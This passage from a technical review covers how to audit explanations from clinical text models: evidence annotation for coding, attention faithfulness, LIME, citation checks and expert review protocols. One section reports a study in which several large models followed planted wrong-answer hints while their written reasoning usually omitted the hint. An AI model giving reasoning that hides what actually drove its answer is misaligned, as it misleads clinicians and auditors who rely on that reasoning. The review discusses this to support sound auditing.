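Blood tests are another case where medical evidence may not be acceptable documentation. High blood sugar defines diabetes, yet a coding guide from the American insurer Humana warns that coders cannot interpret glucose values or HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The official American rules, CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines*, treat COVID-19 similarly. If a patient without symptoms tests positive but no doctor has recorded a diagnosis, the coder has to ask the doctor,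 because the test could be wrong. If the doctor has written that the patient has COVID-19, the coder doesn't need a test result, but "probable COVID-19" is not enough. Federal law requires coders in the United States to follow the guidelines, as the previous edition, CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 2025 Guidelines*, notes.

A coding model that relies on glucose values may be medically sensible and still produce codes that a coder cannot defend. But for a model that searches records for undiagnosed diabetes, a high glucose value is excellent evidence, while "known diabetic" is useless because someone has already made the diagnosis.

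### Hard cases

"No evidence of pneumonia" is a good reason not to assign a pneumonia code. The rule for marking relevant words should state whether evidence against a label counts, and readers should mark the whole phrase. A model that highlights only "pneumonia" may still have used the "no", because self-attention may already have mixed the negation into the vector for "pneumonia".

A family history such as "Mother had type 2 diabetes" raises the chance that the patient has diabetes, partly through inherited risk, but it doesn't document that the patient has it. It would be relevant to a forecast of who will develop the disease. Under CDC guidelines, a patient's own cancer gets a personal-history code after surgeons have removed it, if there is no further treatment at that site and no sign of remaining cancer there. "Breast cancer" can therefore support either a current-cancer code or a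 personal-history code, depending on the words around it.

For a model that forecasts whether a patient will leave hospital within a day, "home tomorrow" in a nurse's note is a very good predictor, although it describes a plan and not the patient's health. A hospital that only wants to know how many beds will be free can accept the phrase as relevant. If the hospital wants a forecast before the team has decided on discharge, the phrase is unhelpful because it reports that decision. If the nurse wrote the note after the time of the forecast, the phrase should never count as relevant, because the model would not have it in real use. The auditor therefore needs to know when staff entered each note.

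Timing also affects whether a drug is relevant. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) found that some coding models highlighted "acyclovir", an antiviral drug, along with "shingles". They argue that a drug the patient took before admission hints at a disease but should not be the main explanation for the code, and that a drug given after the diagnosis explains nothing about it.

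Some words are relevant only in combination. Under the American guidelines, coders presume that two conditions are related if the ICD index links them by the word "with", unless the record clearly states otherwise or another guideline requires a documented link. "Diabetes" in one paragraph and "neuropathy" (nerve damage) in another can thus justify a code for diabetes with neuropathy, which neither word justifies alone. A list of single relevant words cannot express this. Beckh and colleagues describe a patient in existing data who had smoked for seven years "in the distant past", where only the quoted words were marked as evidence for a history of nicotine dependence. Readers should mark such words as a group, and the auditor should give full credit only when the model finds the whole group.

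### Marking evidence before or after the model runs

Experts can mark the evidence in a record before anyone sees the model's output, or they can judge the words that the model has highlighted. The second approach is much quicker, but it tends to produce higher agreement.

In *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional coders reviewed 302 hospital charts from MIMIC-III, an American intensive-care database, and highlighted the text that justified each code. When two of them marked the same three charts independently, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After they reviewed each other's marks and settled their differences, it rose to 0.97. They had often marked different mentions of the same condition, and each could accept the other's choice.

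Experts will therefore accept many words that they would not have marked themselves. Acceptance was similarly high in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019), where doctors verifying evidence that other doctors had marked rejected only 7.1% of the snippets. Those snippets were presumably well chosen, but a model's highlights benefit from the same readiness to accept a reasonable suggestion.

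Beckh and colleagues compared highlights from encoder-based coding models with the MDACE coders' evidence. In about 80% of cases, the best model found at least one correct token. Two of the researchers then reviewed the cases with no overlap and accepted 46% of them as equivalent in meaning, which would raise the figure to nearly 90%. Some of this increase is a fair correction, since the model had found another valid mention. But the researchers compared the strings without their context, so they could have accepted "diabetes" from a sentence about the patient's mother.

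Judging highlights afterwards also cannot show what the model missed. Suppose a note contains five statements that support heart failure and the model highlights two. A reviewer who sees only the highlights accepts both, and the model scores 100%. A model that highlighted one obvious word per note could get the same score. If the evidence had been marked beforehand, the reviewer would see that the model found only two of the five statements. Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because each model is judged on a different set of words.

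Evidence marked in advance can be incomplete, because coders normally stop once they have enough to justify a code. Cheng and colleagues let their hospital coders work this way but asked a second team, which coded doctors' fees for 52 of the patients, to mark all the evidence it could find. The hospital coders marked an average of 13 spans per chart and the second team marked 107, though the second team also assigned almost three times as many codes.

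If the coder marked one mention of "hypertension" and the model highlighted another, a strict comparison counts an error. Cheng and colleagues therefore also calculated scores that accept the same word anywhere in the document. For a model trained to attend to marked evidence, this raised precision from 40.5% to 65.3%. The looser comparison can also produce false matches, such as "hr" for "hour" with "hr" for "heart rate".

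The best compromise is probably to mark the evidence first and then have experts judge the model's unmatched highlights, mixed with other words from the note so that the experts cannot tell which words the model chose. The auditor should report the scores from before and after this review.

### How the rule changes the score

Few public datasets link codes to evidence. *MDACE* is still a common choice, and *Code Like Humans* (2025), which presents a coding system built from several language-model agents, uses it for evaluation. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) added a dataset of 150 discharge summaries with a much broader rule for what counts as evidence. Annotators with medical degrees marked any text they believed supported a code, including drugs and test results. They marked about 36 spans per document for 15 codes, while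 Li and colleagues counted 14 spans for 12 codes in *MDACE*.

Their examples for type 2 diabetes include a glucose reading of 113 and an HbA1c of 7.8, neither of which a coder following Humana's guide could use. Their examples for long-term use of anticoagulants include aspirin and Plavix. Both are antiplatelet drugs, which ICD classifies separately from anticoagulants, so even the generous rule doesn't seem to justify including them.

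Li and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini 2 Flash to quote the evidence for a given code. For high blood pressure, its token F1 against the annotators' marks was 27.0%. When the prompt included examples the annotators had marked in five other notes, F1 rose to 53.8%. A low score can therefore mean that the model hasn't been told what the annotators count as evidence, rather than that it overlooks the evidence.

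The length of the evidence also matters. Puts and colleagues trained an encoder on 1,000 Spanish case reports to find either the full evidence for each code or only its lead term, the keyword a coder would look up in the ICD index. For a patient with alcoholic cirrhosis of the liver, the lead term is "cirrhosis". The encoder's F1 was 0.65 for full evidence and 0.80 for lead terms.

### Focus scores

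Once the relevant tokens are known, the auditor can measure a model's focus. Let R be the set of relevant tokens and T the k tokens with the highest attribution scores. Precision, recall and F1, the measures from the Japanese concept-marking study, then take this form:

$$P=\frac{|T\cap R|}{k},\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{|T\cap R|}{|R|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,|T\cap R|}{k+|R|}$$

Evidence mass doesn't need a cutoff. It is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant tokens, where a is a token's score:

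$$\text{Mass}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}a_i}{\sum_{i}a_i}$$

This works directly for attention weights, which are never negative. Other methods can produce negative scores, so the auditor has to decide how to handle them and should report that decision.

In an invented example, a model assigns a code for type 2 diabetes to the note "Type 2 diabetes on insulin, mother also diabetic".

| | Type | 2 | diabetes | on | insulin | mother | also | diabetic |
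|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of attribution** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The top four words are "insulin", "diabetes", "diabetic" and "Type". How good that looks depends on whether the rule accepts drugs as evidence.

| Rule | Relevant words | Precision in top 4 | Recall | F1 | Evidence mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Type, 2, diabetes | 50% | 67% | 57% | 45% |
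| Diagnosis or drug | Type, 2, diabetes, insulin | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

The model is the same in both rows. Under the stricter rule, its evidence mass of 45% is only 7.5 points above the 37.5% that evenly spread attribution would give, since three of the note's eight words are relevant. Auditors should report this baseline, especially when notes differ in length.

The number of tokens selected for each code, k, can largely determine a result. Li and colleagues selected the 200 tokens that received the most attention for each code in PLM-ICD, an encoder-based coding model. Its token F1 was 4.3%, compared with 30.1% for Gemini's quotations. But the annotators had marked so few tokens that PLM-ICD's F1 would have been only about 13% even if its selection had included all of them. In a separate test limited to the 50 most common codes, with 50 tokens per code, PLM-ICD scored 8.1% and Gemini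 29.4%, so the long list was not the only reason for the gap. The two models also had different tasks. Gemini was given the correct code and had to find support for it, so its quotations don't show which words it would have used to choose a code itself.

### Evidence mass in the 2019 clinical trial study

Evidence mass was in use before the current generation of models. Lehman and colleagues built a dataset of 10,137 questions about 2,419 articles on clinical trials. Each question was whether a treatment had significantly increased, significantly decreased, or not significantly changed an outcome, and doctors marked the passage that gave the answer. Their models were recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text in order, with an attention layer on top.

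Without special training, the attention layer put 4.7% of its weight on the evidence doctors had marked. The researchers then pretrained the layer on those marks before training the whole model to answer the questions. Even so, the evidence received less than 14% of the attention, and at most 12.9% on the test articles.

That is low, but the articles averaged about 4,200 tokens and the evidence was a short passage. A simpler model in the study, which was barely better than chance at telling evidence from other text, had an evidence mass of 1.2%, roughly a tenth of the pretrained attention's. The pretrained attention also ranked a random evidence token above a random other token 88% of the time, even though most of its weight was spread over thousands of other tokens.

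The pretraining increased this model's attention on the evidence but did not make it more accurate. Its F1 on the questions was 0.508 before and 0.505 after. A variant whose attention also depended on the question improved slightly, from 0.505 to 0.520. A neural network given only the marked evidence reached 0.739, so finding the right passage clearly mattered, but a higher evidence mass was a poor guide to whether the model would answer correctly.

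### Physicians' and models' judgements of relevance

*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) compared newer generative models with 36 physician trainees, who were medical students or more senior, on 1,300 exam-style questions about patient cases. At least three trainees answered each question and labelled every sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. The researchers kept only the labels of trainees who had answered correctly, and took the majority vote.

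For three open models, the researchers scored the sentences with ContextCite, which estimates how much each sentence contributed to the answer. If the trainees had marked k sentences as highly relevant, the researchers took the k highest-scoring sentences as the model's selection. They gave GPT-4o the trainees' instructions and had it label the sentences directly. The trainees had not seen any of the models' selections, so the same standard applied to every model.

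Agreement with the trainees was 65.9% for Llama-70B, 56.2% for Qwen-14B, 47.7% for GPT-4o and 44.9% for Qwen-72B. GPT-4o's figure is not comparable with the others because it is based on the model's self-report rather than a measured contribution. All four figures are hard to judge without a baseline. If the trainees marked half the sentences in a case, random choices would agree with them half the time.

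Hao and colleagues then deleted every sentence not labeled highly relevant and tested the models again. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on the four question sets for each source of labels.

| Question set | Full case | Trainees' labels | GPT-4o's own labels | Llama-70B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (precision medicine) | 95.6% | 96.4% | 97.4% | 93.2% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 68.5% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 69.2% |
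| MedBullets | 74.5% | 84.1% | 83.1% | 74.6% |
| MedXpertQA | 16.4% | 41.2% | 25.2% | 38.8% |

The trainees' labels led to large gains on three of the sets, but removing irrelevant text may not be the only reason. The labels came from trainees who had found the right answer, and the instructions defined highly relevant sentences as those that point strongly to it. Keeping only those sentences removes distractions but also gives the model a hint, which wouldn't be available for a real patient whose diagnosis is still unknown. GPT-4o's own labels, which don't have this advantage, worked about as well on every set except MedXpertQA.

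Hao and colleagues define the spurious rate as the share of a model's correct answers that became wrong after the deletions. It ranged from 2.1% to 6.5% for GPT-4o and from 8.8% to 18.5% for Qwen-14B. They interpret a high rate as a sign that the model relied on irrelevant information, but it could also mean that the trainees' standard of relevance was too narrow. A physician who reviewed the labels found that the low-relevance text contained more negative findings and more of the patient's history, such as medication and travel. The instructions had classed details that merely "help rule out alternatives" as low-relevance. If a case no longer mentions that the patient has no fever, a model may reasonably choose an infection that it had previously ruled out.

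## Whether the highlighted words actually drove the output

A focus score measures how well a model's highlighted words match the ones an expert would choose, but it means little if the model didn't rely on those words. An explanation therefore has to be both plausible, meaning it convinces a human expert, and faithful, meaning it accurately reflects what caused the output. A clinician can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires an experiment on the model.

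### Four combinations

In an invented example, two classifiers read the note "Transferred from ward 7 with fever and crackles", and both give pneumonia a probability of 0.90. Model A relies on "crackles". Model B relies on "ward 7", because ward 7 was the chest ward in the hospital that supplied its training notes. The table shows each model's probability after an auditor deletes the highlighted words.

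| Highlight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **"crackles"** | Plausible and faithful (falls to 0.45) | Plausible but unfaithful (falls to 0.88) |
| **"ward 7"** | Implausible and unfaithful (falls to 0.89) | Implausible but faithful (falls to 0.40) |

A clinician who sees "crackles" highlighted will approve of both models, but Model B will fail in a hospital where ward 7 treats fractures. For Model B, highlighting "ward 7" looks worse but is far more useful because it shows what the model relied on. Highlighting the word "Posting" exposed a similar flaw in Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of religious posts. Highlighting "ward 7" for Model A could lead developers to retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it.

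### The dispute over attention

Attention weights could easily produce the misleading highlight on Model B, because the vector at the position of "crackles" may already contain information from "ward 7". Jain and Wallace (2019) started a long dispute about whether attention weights are faithful with *Attention is not Explanation*. They mainly studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, one to recognise whether a summary had a diabetes code and the other to tell acute from chronic anaemia.

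Their first premise was that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared how attention, gradients and deletion ranked the words, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the two clinical tasks, attention's average agreement with the other measures was between 0.38 and 0.47. For a simpler model that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients was 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia, which suggests that mixing context between words partly explains the lower agreement. Thousands of irrelevant words in a long summary can also lower tau, but gradients and deletion were affected by the same noise and still generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

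The second premise was that different attention weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed and shuffled its attention weights. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the alternative weights favoured "was", yet the prediction was the same. Such alternatives were common. The main exception was summaries of patients with diabetes, where shuffling the weights often changed the prediction substantially. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these summaries were almost sure signs of the diagnosis.

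Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but objected to the second. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for each text, so they had not shown that any real model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one possible, because a classifier that reduces 179 words to a single number can reach that number in many ways.

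They then ran four tests of their own. They gave every word equal attention to see whether the task needed attention. They retrained the model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention normally varies. They trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while attending to different words. Finally, they used attention weights from different models to guide a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 for the clinical tasks.

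| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Equal attention | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Adversary | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Simple classifier, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple classifier, original's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple classifier, adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 |

Attention clearly improved performance on both clinical tasks. On a news task, giving every word equal weight barely reduced performance, so shuffling the weights there could not reveal much. The retrained models also differed considerably in which words they attended to in summaries without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those summaries less surprising.

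The adversary results support both sides. A real model can match the original's accuracy with different attention, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found. For diabetes, the original's attention guided the simple classifier much better than the adversary's did. But that test used a more extreme adversary, whose own F1 had dropped to 0.690, and for anaemia the two guides were equally good. Even a good guide shows only that the highlighted words predict the label, and the original model may have relied on other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and warned against treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

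### Attention in current models

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why anyone would use attention to get faithful importance scores when other methods, such as integrated gradients, are designed to produce them. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the faithfulness of attention as contested and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) calls raw attention an unreliable causal explanation, though developers still use it widely for debugging.

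Researchers now tend to process attention further or intervene on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists two standard methods for transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace information up from the input. Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the whole network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a shift towards switching off individual attention heads and seeing what changes.

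In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used deletion to calibrate attention in generative models. For each of 2,000 training examples, they blocked random parts of the input 32 times and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. They then learned how much weight to give each attention head when predicting those changes. On new texts, the calibrated weights were about as accurate as many rounds of deletion and took less than half the time of running the model once. Simply averaging the heads did poorly for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. The tests used news articles and general questions, so a hospital would have to check the method on its own notes. An uncalibrated attention map is best treated as a guess about which words to delete first.

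### LIME on hospital length of stay

Methods designed to measure importance need the same check. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT, an encoder, on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They used LIME to explain the predictions.

Deletion curves for 20 summaries show how the model's confidence changed as LIME's ten top-ranked tokens were removed one at a time. Confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two tokens and changed little after the third or fourth. Removing random tokens caused a gentler decline. LIME had therefore found a few tokens that mattered, but most of the list had little further effect. A clinician who reads all ten may look for meaning in words that hardly influenced the prediction.

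The researchers also pooled the top ten tokens from each of 20 summaries, 200 in total. The most frequent included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After the researchers filtered these out, the list included "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy", a camera examination of the bladder. The filtered list is more plausible but may be less faithful to what drove the output. "No" can reverse the meaning of a finding, and underscores in MIMIC-IV notes stand for deleted personal details, so their number could reflect the type or length of a note. An auditor should delete such tokens from the input and measure the effect on the output before hiding them from the explanation.

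In the last demonstration, LIME made 500 variants of an invented note about a woman with chest pain by masking random words. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability of a long stay above 0.75, including one with fragments such as "Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin". LIME fits its linear model to these outputs, so if the classifier behaves strangely on broken text, the scores partly describe that behaviour. It is unclear how strange the behaviour was in this case, because Miok and colleagues don't give the probability for the intact note, and a chest-pain note was already unlike the kidney-stone summaries in the training data.

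### GPT-4o as an explainer of another model

A generative model could run the deletion experiments itself and report the results. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, using GPT-4o to explain BioLinkBERT, an encoder that judged whether medical studies used rigorous methods. For each of 200 studies, GPT-4o first received the encoder's output with each token masked in turn. It then chose further combinations of tokens to mask over ten rounds and finally gave every token a score.

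Zhou and colleagues compared its scores with those from SHAP and integrated gradients, using the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which turns a deletion curve into a single number:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(P(x)-P(x^{(i)})\right)$$

Here P(x) is the original probability, and x with the superscript (i) is the text without its i highest-scoring tokens. The researchers adapted the formula so that a method also gets credit when masking a token it scored as negative raises the probability. SHAP scored 0.222 and integrated gradients 0.225, so masking tokens in the order these methods ranked them moved the probability in the expected direction by about 22 percentage points on average. GPT-4o scored 0.025 when given only the tokens' positions and 0.029 when given the tokens themselves. It also treated "pilot" as a sign of rigour, although the rating criteria and the other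 two methods counted the word against a study.

GPT-4o had the results of masking each token separately, which already amount to a basic explanation, and of masking 100 to 300 further combinations of tokens. SHAP needed only 86 masked versions for a text of 512 tokens. GPT-4o therefore had enough data, but it seems to have failed to turn hundreds of numbers into consistent scores. It is an old model, and the researchers gave it no worked examples. A newer model could write code to calculate the scores, but the explanation would then come from an ordinary deletion method.

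SHAP and integrated gradients had nearly the same AOPC, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.367. So two methods can do equally well on a deletion test and still highlight different words.

### Three claims about a generated statement

Suppose a generated discharge summary states that a patient has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. An explanation could make three different claims about that statement:

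- **Source:** a sentence in the notes, such as "known COPD", supports it.
- **Cause:** the model wrote it because of certain words, perhaps the name of an inhaler on another page.
- **Written account:** the model, when asked, attributes it to a breathing test.

The source of an output, its cause, and the written account of that cause can point to different places in the record. A reader can check the source by comparing two sentences. To find the cause, an auditor must change the notes and run the model again, and can't tell whether the written account is true until then.

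*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first claim with ClinTrace, a system built for clinical summaries. ClinTrace averages a generative model's attention over all layers and heads and assigns each generated token to the source sentence with the most attention. For each generated sentence, it then cites the source sentences to which enough of the tokens were assigned. The researchers tested it with a general model, Qwen3-8B, and a medical one, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, on 1,603 radiology reports and 1,405 text-only conversations between doctors and patients. They also asked both models to cite their own sources. The table shows F1 against reference citations, in percent.

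| Method | Qwen3, radiology | Qwen3, conversations | HuatuoGPT, radiology | HuatuoGPT, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace | 92.2 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 94.1 |
| Model's own citations | 28.5 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 41.9 |
| Random citations | 27.3 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 30.3 |

Attention matched the reference citations far better than self-citation did, which barely beat chance for Qwen3. But another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced those references, and Yan and colleagues checked only 100 of its decisions by hand. The references also record which sentences support a statement, so a high score doesn't show that those sentences led the model to write it. Yan and colleagues call the method correlational.

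Citing the right source doesn't make a statement correct either. Claude judged only 63% of HuatuoGPT's statements fully supported by the source document when the citations matched the reference exactly, compared with 42% when they didn't.

ClinTrace also flags statements for which attention is spread thinly over the source. The researchers measured how well this identifies unsupported statements using AUROC, the chance that an unsupported statement is scored as more suspicious than a supported one, where 0.5 is chance level. The AUROC was 0.767 for HuatuoGPT and 0.586 for Qwen3. Withholding the most suspicious 20% of HuatuoGPT's statements raised the supported share of the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. Yan and colleagues credit medical training for the difference between the models, but a comparison of two models with different base versions is not enough to establish that. They also chose the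 best scoring rule for each model on the same data they used to evaluate it, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

### What a verbatim quote can verify

Quotes are easier to check than citations because software can search the source for the exact words. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. Software checked the wording, allowing small differences in formatting, and a language model judged whether the quotes supported every detail of the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, the language model agreed well with two human annotators (kappa 0.86 and 0.81).

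| Model | Claims with a verbatim quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most failures were details missing from the quote. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, but its quote covered only the aspirin and the dose, not the 12 weeks. Such details were often elsewhere in the guideline sections the model had received. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search those sections for the missing evidence, the supported share for Claude Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The first figure was therefore low mostly because the model quoted too little.

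A matching quote proves that the words are in the source, and a reader can then judge whether they support the claim. A supported claim can still be wrong if the guideline is out of date, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A quote also can't show that the model based its advice on the passage. The model may have learned about aspirin in pregnancy during training and found a suitable quote afterwards. An auditor could test this by removing the passage and checking whether the advice changes.

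### Whether written reasoning reflects the cause

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the written reasoning of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each quoting a phrase from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

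This result is weaker evidence against the reasoning than it seems. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the experiment as removing reasoning steps, but the researchers removed text from the question. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question in the experiment describes a baby with silver hair, repeated infections and unusual white blood cells, all signs of Chediak–Higashi syndrome. A model could use every clue and still give the right answer when one is missing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single phrases gives only a lower limit on the phrases' influence.

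They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, which they take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the two rates have different denominators. The rate of help covers only the questions a model first answered wrongly, about eight for ChatGPT. Across all questions, accuracy fell slightly for every model.

Another of their experiments is more convincing because the researchers knew the cause. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question and compared the answers with those given without the hint.

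| Wrong hint | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Changed its original answer | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations usually left out the main reason for the change. Pattern-matching software searched for mentions of the hint and may have missed subtle ones, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time and followed it just as readily. An instruction that names the correct answer is a crude test, so these rates may not apply to subtler cues in a patient's record. They also may not apply to current systems, because newer models have replaced all three.

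Written reasoning can still influence an answer, since a generative model's earlier words become part of its input. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) tested this in two medical models that take both images and text. Changing one attribute in the stated reasoning altered 32.5% of one model's previously correct answers and 46.0% of the other's. The effect was stronger when the models continued from the edited reasoning than when the edit appeared in a new prompt, by 39.8 points in one model and 4.9 in the other.

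These findings are compatible with those of Afolabi and colleagues. A hint can lead a model to write reasoning in favour of option B, and that reasoning can then help to produce the answer "B" without mentioning the hint. An auditor who edits the reasoning will find that it affects the answer, but won't discover what shaped it. Examining the model's internal computations might help, but *A rubric landscape* found no clinical study that compared them with written reasoning.

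### Tests for each kind of model

The available tests depend on the type of explanation and on how much access the auditor has.

| Explanation | Encoder-based classifier | Open generative model | Closed generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted words** | Delete them and compare the change with random deletions | Delete them and rescore the original answer | Delete them and compare short answers over many runs |
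| **Citation or quote** | Not part of the output | Check the wording and support, then delete the passage to test cause | The same, with repeated runs |
| **Written reasoning** | Not part of the output | Edit a step and make the model continue from it, or plant a cue | Plant a cue and see whether the reasoning mentions it |

Encoder-based classifiers are easier to test than generative models because each highlight is meant to explain a single score. If a generative model writes an explanation for a classifier, the auditor should apply the same deletion test to the words it names as to any other highlight. For both kinds of model, the auditor should delete repeated mentions of a finding together.

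Planted cues work best when they resemble something in real records. In the wrong-side X-ray task, for example, an auditor could add a remark to the order saying that a colleague has already checked the report. If GPT-4o then stops reporting an obvious error and its reasoning covers only the anatomy, the reasoning has left out what changed the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the auditor learns only that this remark didn't change the verdict on that report.

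## How experts review individual cases

Deleting words or planting a cue can show what influenced a model's output, but someone with clinical training still has to judge whether those words were good evidence for that patient. Researchers usually ask experts to review a set of cases along with the model's explanations. The findings depend heavily on how the researchers chose the cases and whether they defined a good explanation before the review.

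### Illustrations and audits

Huang and colleagues illustrate ClinicalBERT's attention with a map of one of the model's 144 attention heads on one sentence, which they describe as representative of the notes in MIMIC-III. They don't say how they chose the head, they give no predicted risk for the sentence, and they had no clinician review the map. The paper uses physicians' opinions only as ratings of how similar 30 pairs of medical terms are. The model's vectors matched those ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), but this tests how the model represents medical terms, not the accuracy of its predictions.

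An example attention map can show what a method produces, but it is poor evidence about a model, because there are so many maps to choose from that even a badly flawed model could produce a plausible one. Suppose each of a model's 144 attention heads has a 2% chance of highlighting two sensible-looking words by luck. If the heads were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁴, or about 95%.

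In an audit, the auditor fixes the cases and the criteria beforehand and reports every result, including the awkward ones.

### A review protocol

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether ClinicalBERT and GPT-4o use the right words when they flag wrong-side errors in X-ray reports. The auditor starts with a question whose answer could show that they don't, such as how often a model's five top-ranked words include both the wrong side and the body part it conflicts with. "Are the explanations reasonable?" is too vague to test this.

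The auditor next writes down a sampling rule, before opening any reports. A simple random draw would contain very few wrong-side errors, because they are rare. The auditor can instead draw separately from the correct alarms, the false alarms, the missed errors and the reports that the model rightly passed, then weight the results by how common each group is. The sample needs to include correct alarms because the model can reach a right answer through a shortcut. The number of cases needed depends on how rare a failure the audit has to find.

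Reviewers should not know which model produced an explanation or whether the model's answer was correct. A radiologist who knows that GPT-4o missed an error will look for a flaw in its reasoning and probably find one. Hiding the model's identity is hard when one model's explanation is a set of coloured words and the other's is a paragraph. The auditor can reduce both to lists of words, but this discards part of what GPT-4o wrote. Having another language model rewrite both explanations in a common style is riskier, because the reviewers then judge the rewriting too.

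Reviewers should read each report and record their own verdict and evidence before seeing any model output. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which people relied more on an AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

Reviewers score each case with a written rubric. They should score separately whether each highlighted word counts as evidence under the chosen rule of relevance, whether the highlighted words support the verdict, whether anything important is missing, and whether the explanation contains a false statement. With a single "quality" score, a reviewer might give a 3 both to an explanation that is clear but wrong and to one that is correct but muddled. The auditor can test the rubric on spare cases but should not change it after that.

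At least two reviewers should score the cases independently, and the auditor should calculate their agreement before they discuss the cases. The *MDACE* coders agreed far more after they had reviewed each other's marks, but their agreement beforehand is a better guide to how a new coder would mark the same chart. A third reviewer can then decide the disputed cases, and the auditor should keep the original scores alongside the final ones.

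The final report should include a table with a row for every case, showing the text the model received, its output, the explanation and each reviewer's scores. Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from publishing notes, but hospitals can sometimes share them with researchers who sign a data use agreement. If sharing the notes is also impossible, the auditor can at least publish the scores for every case.

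### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In an invented example, two radiologists judge the same 100 highlighted words.

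| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 70 | 10 |
| **A rejects** | 10 | 10 |

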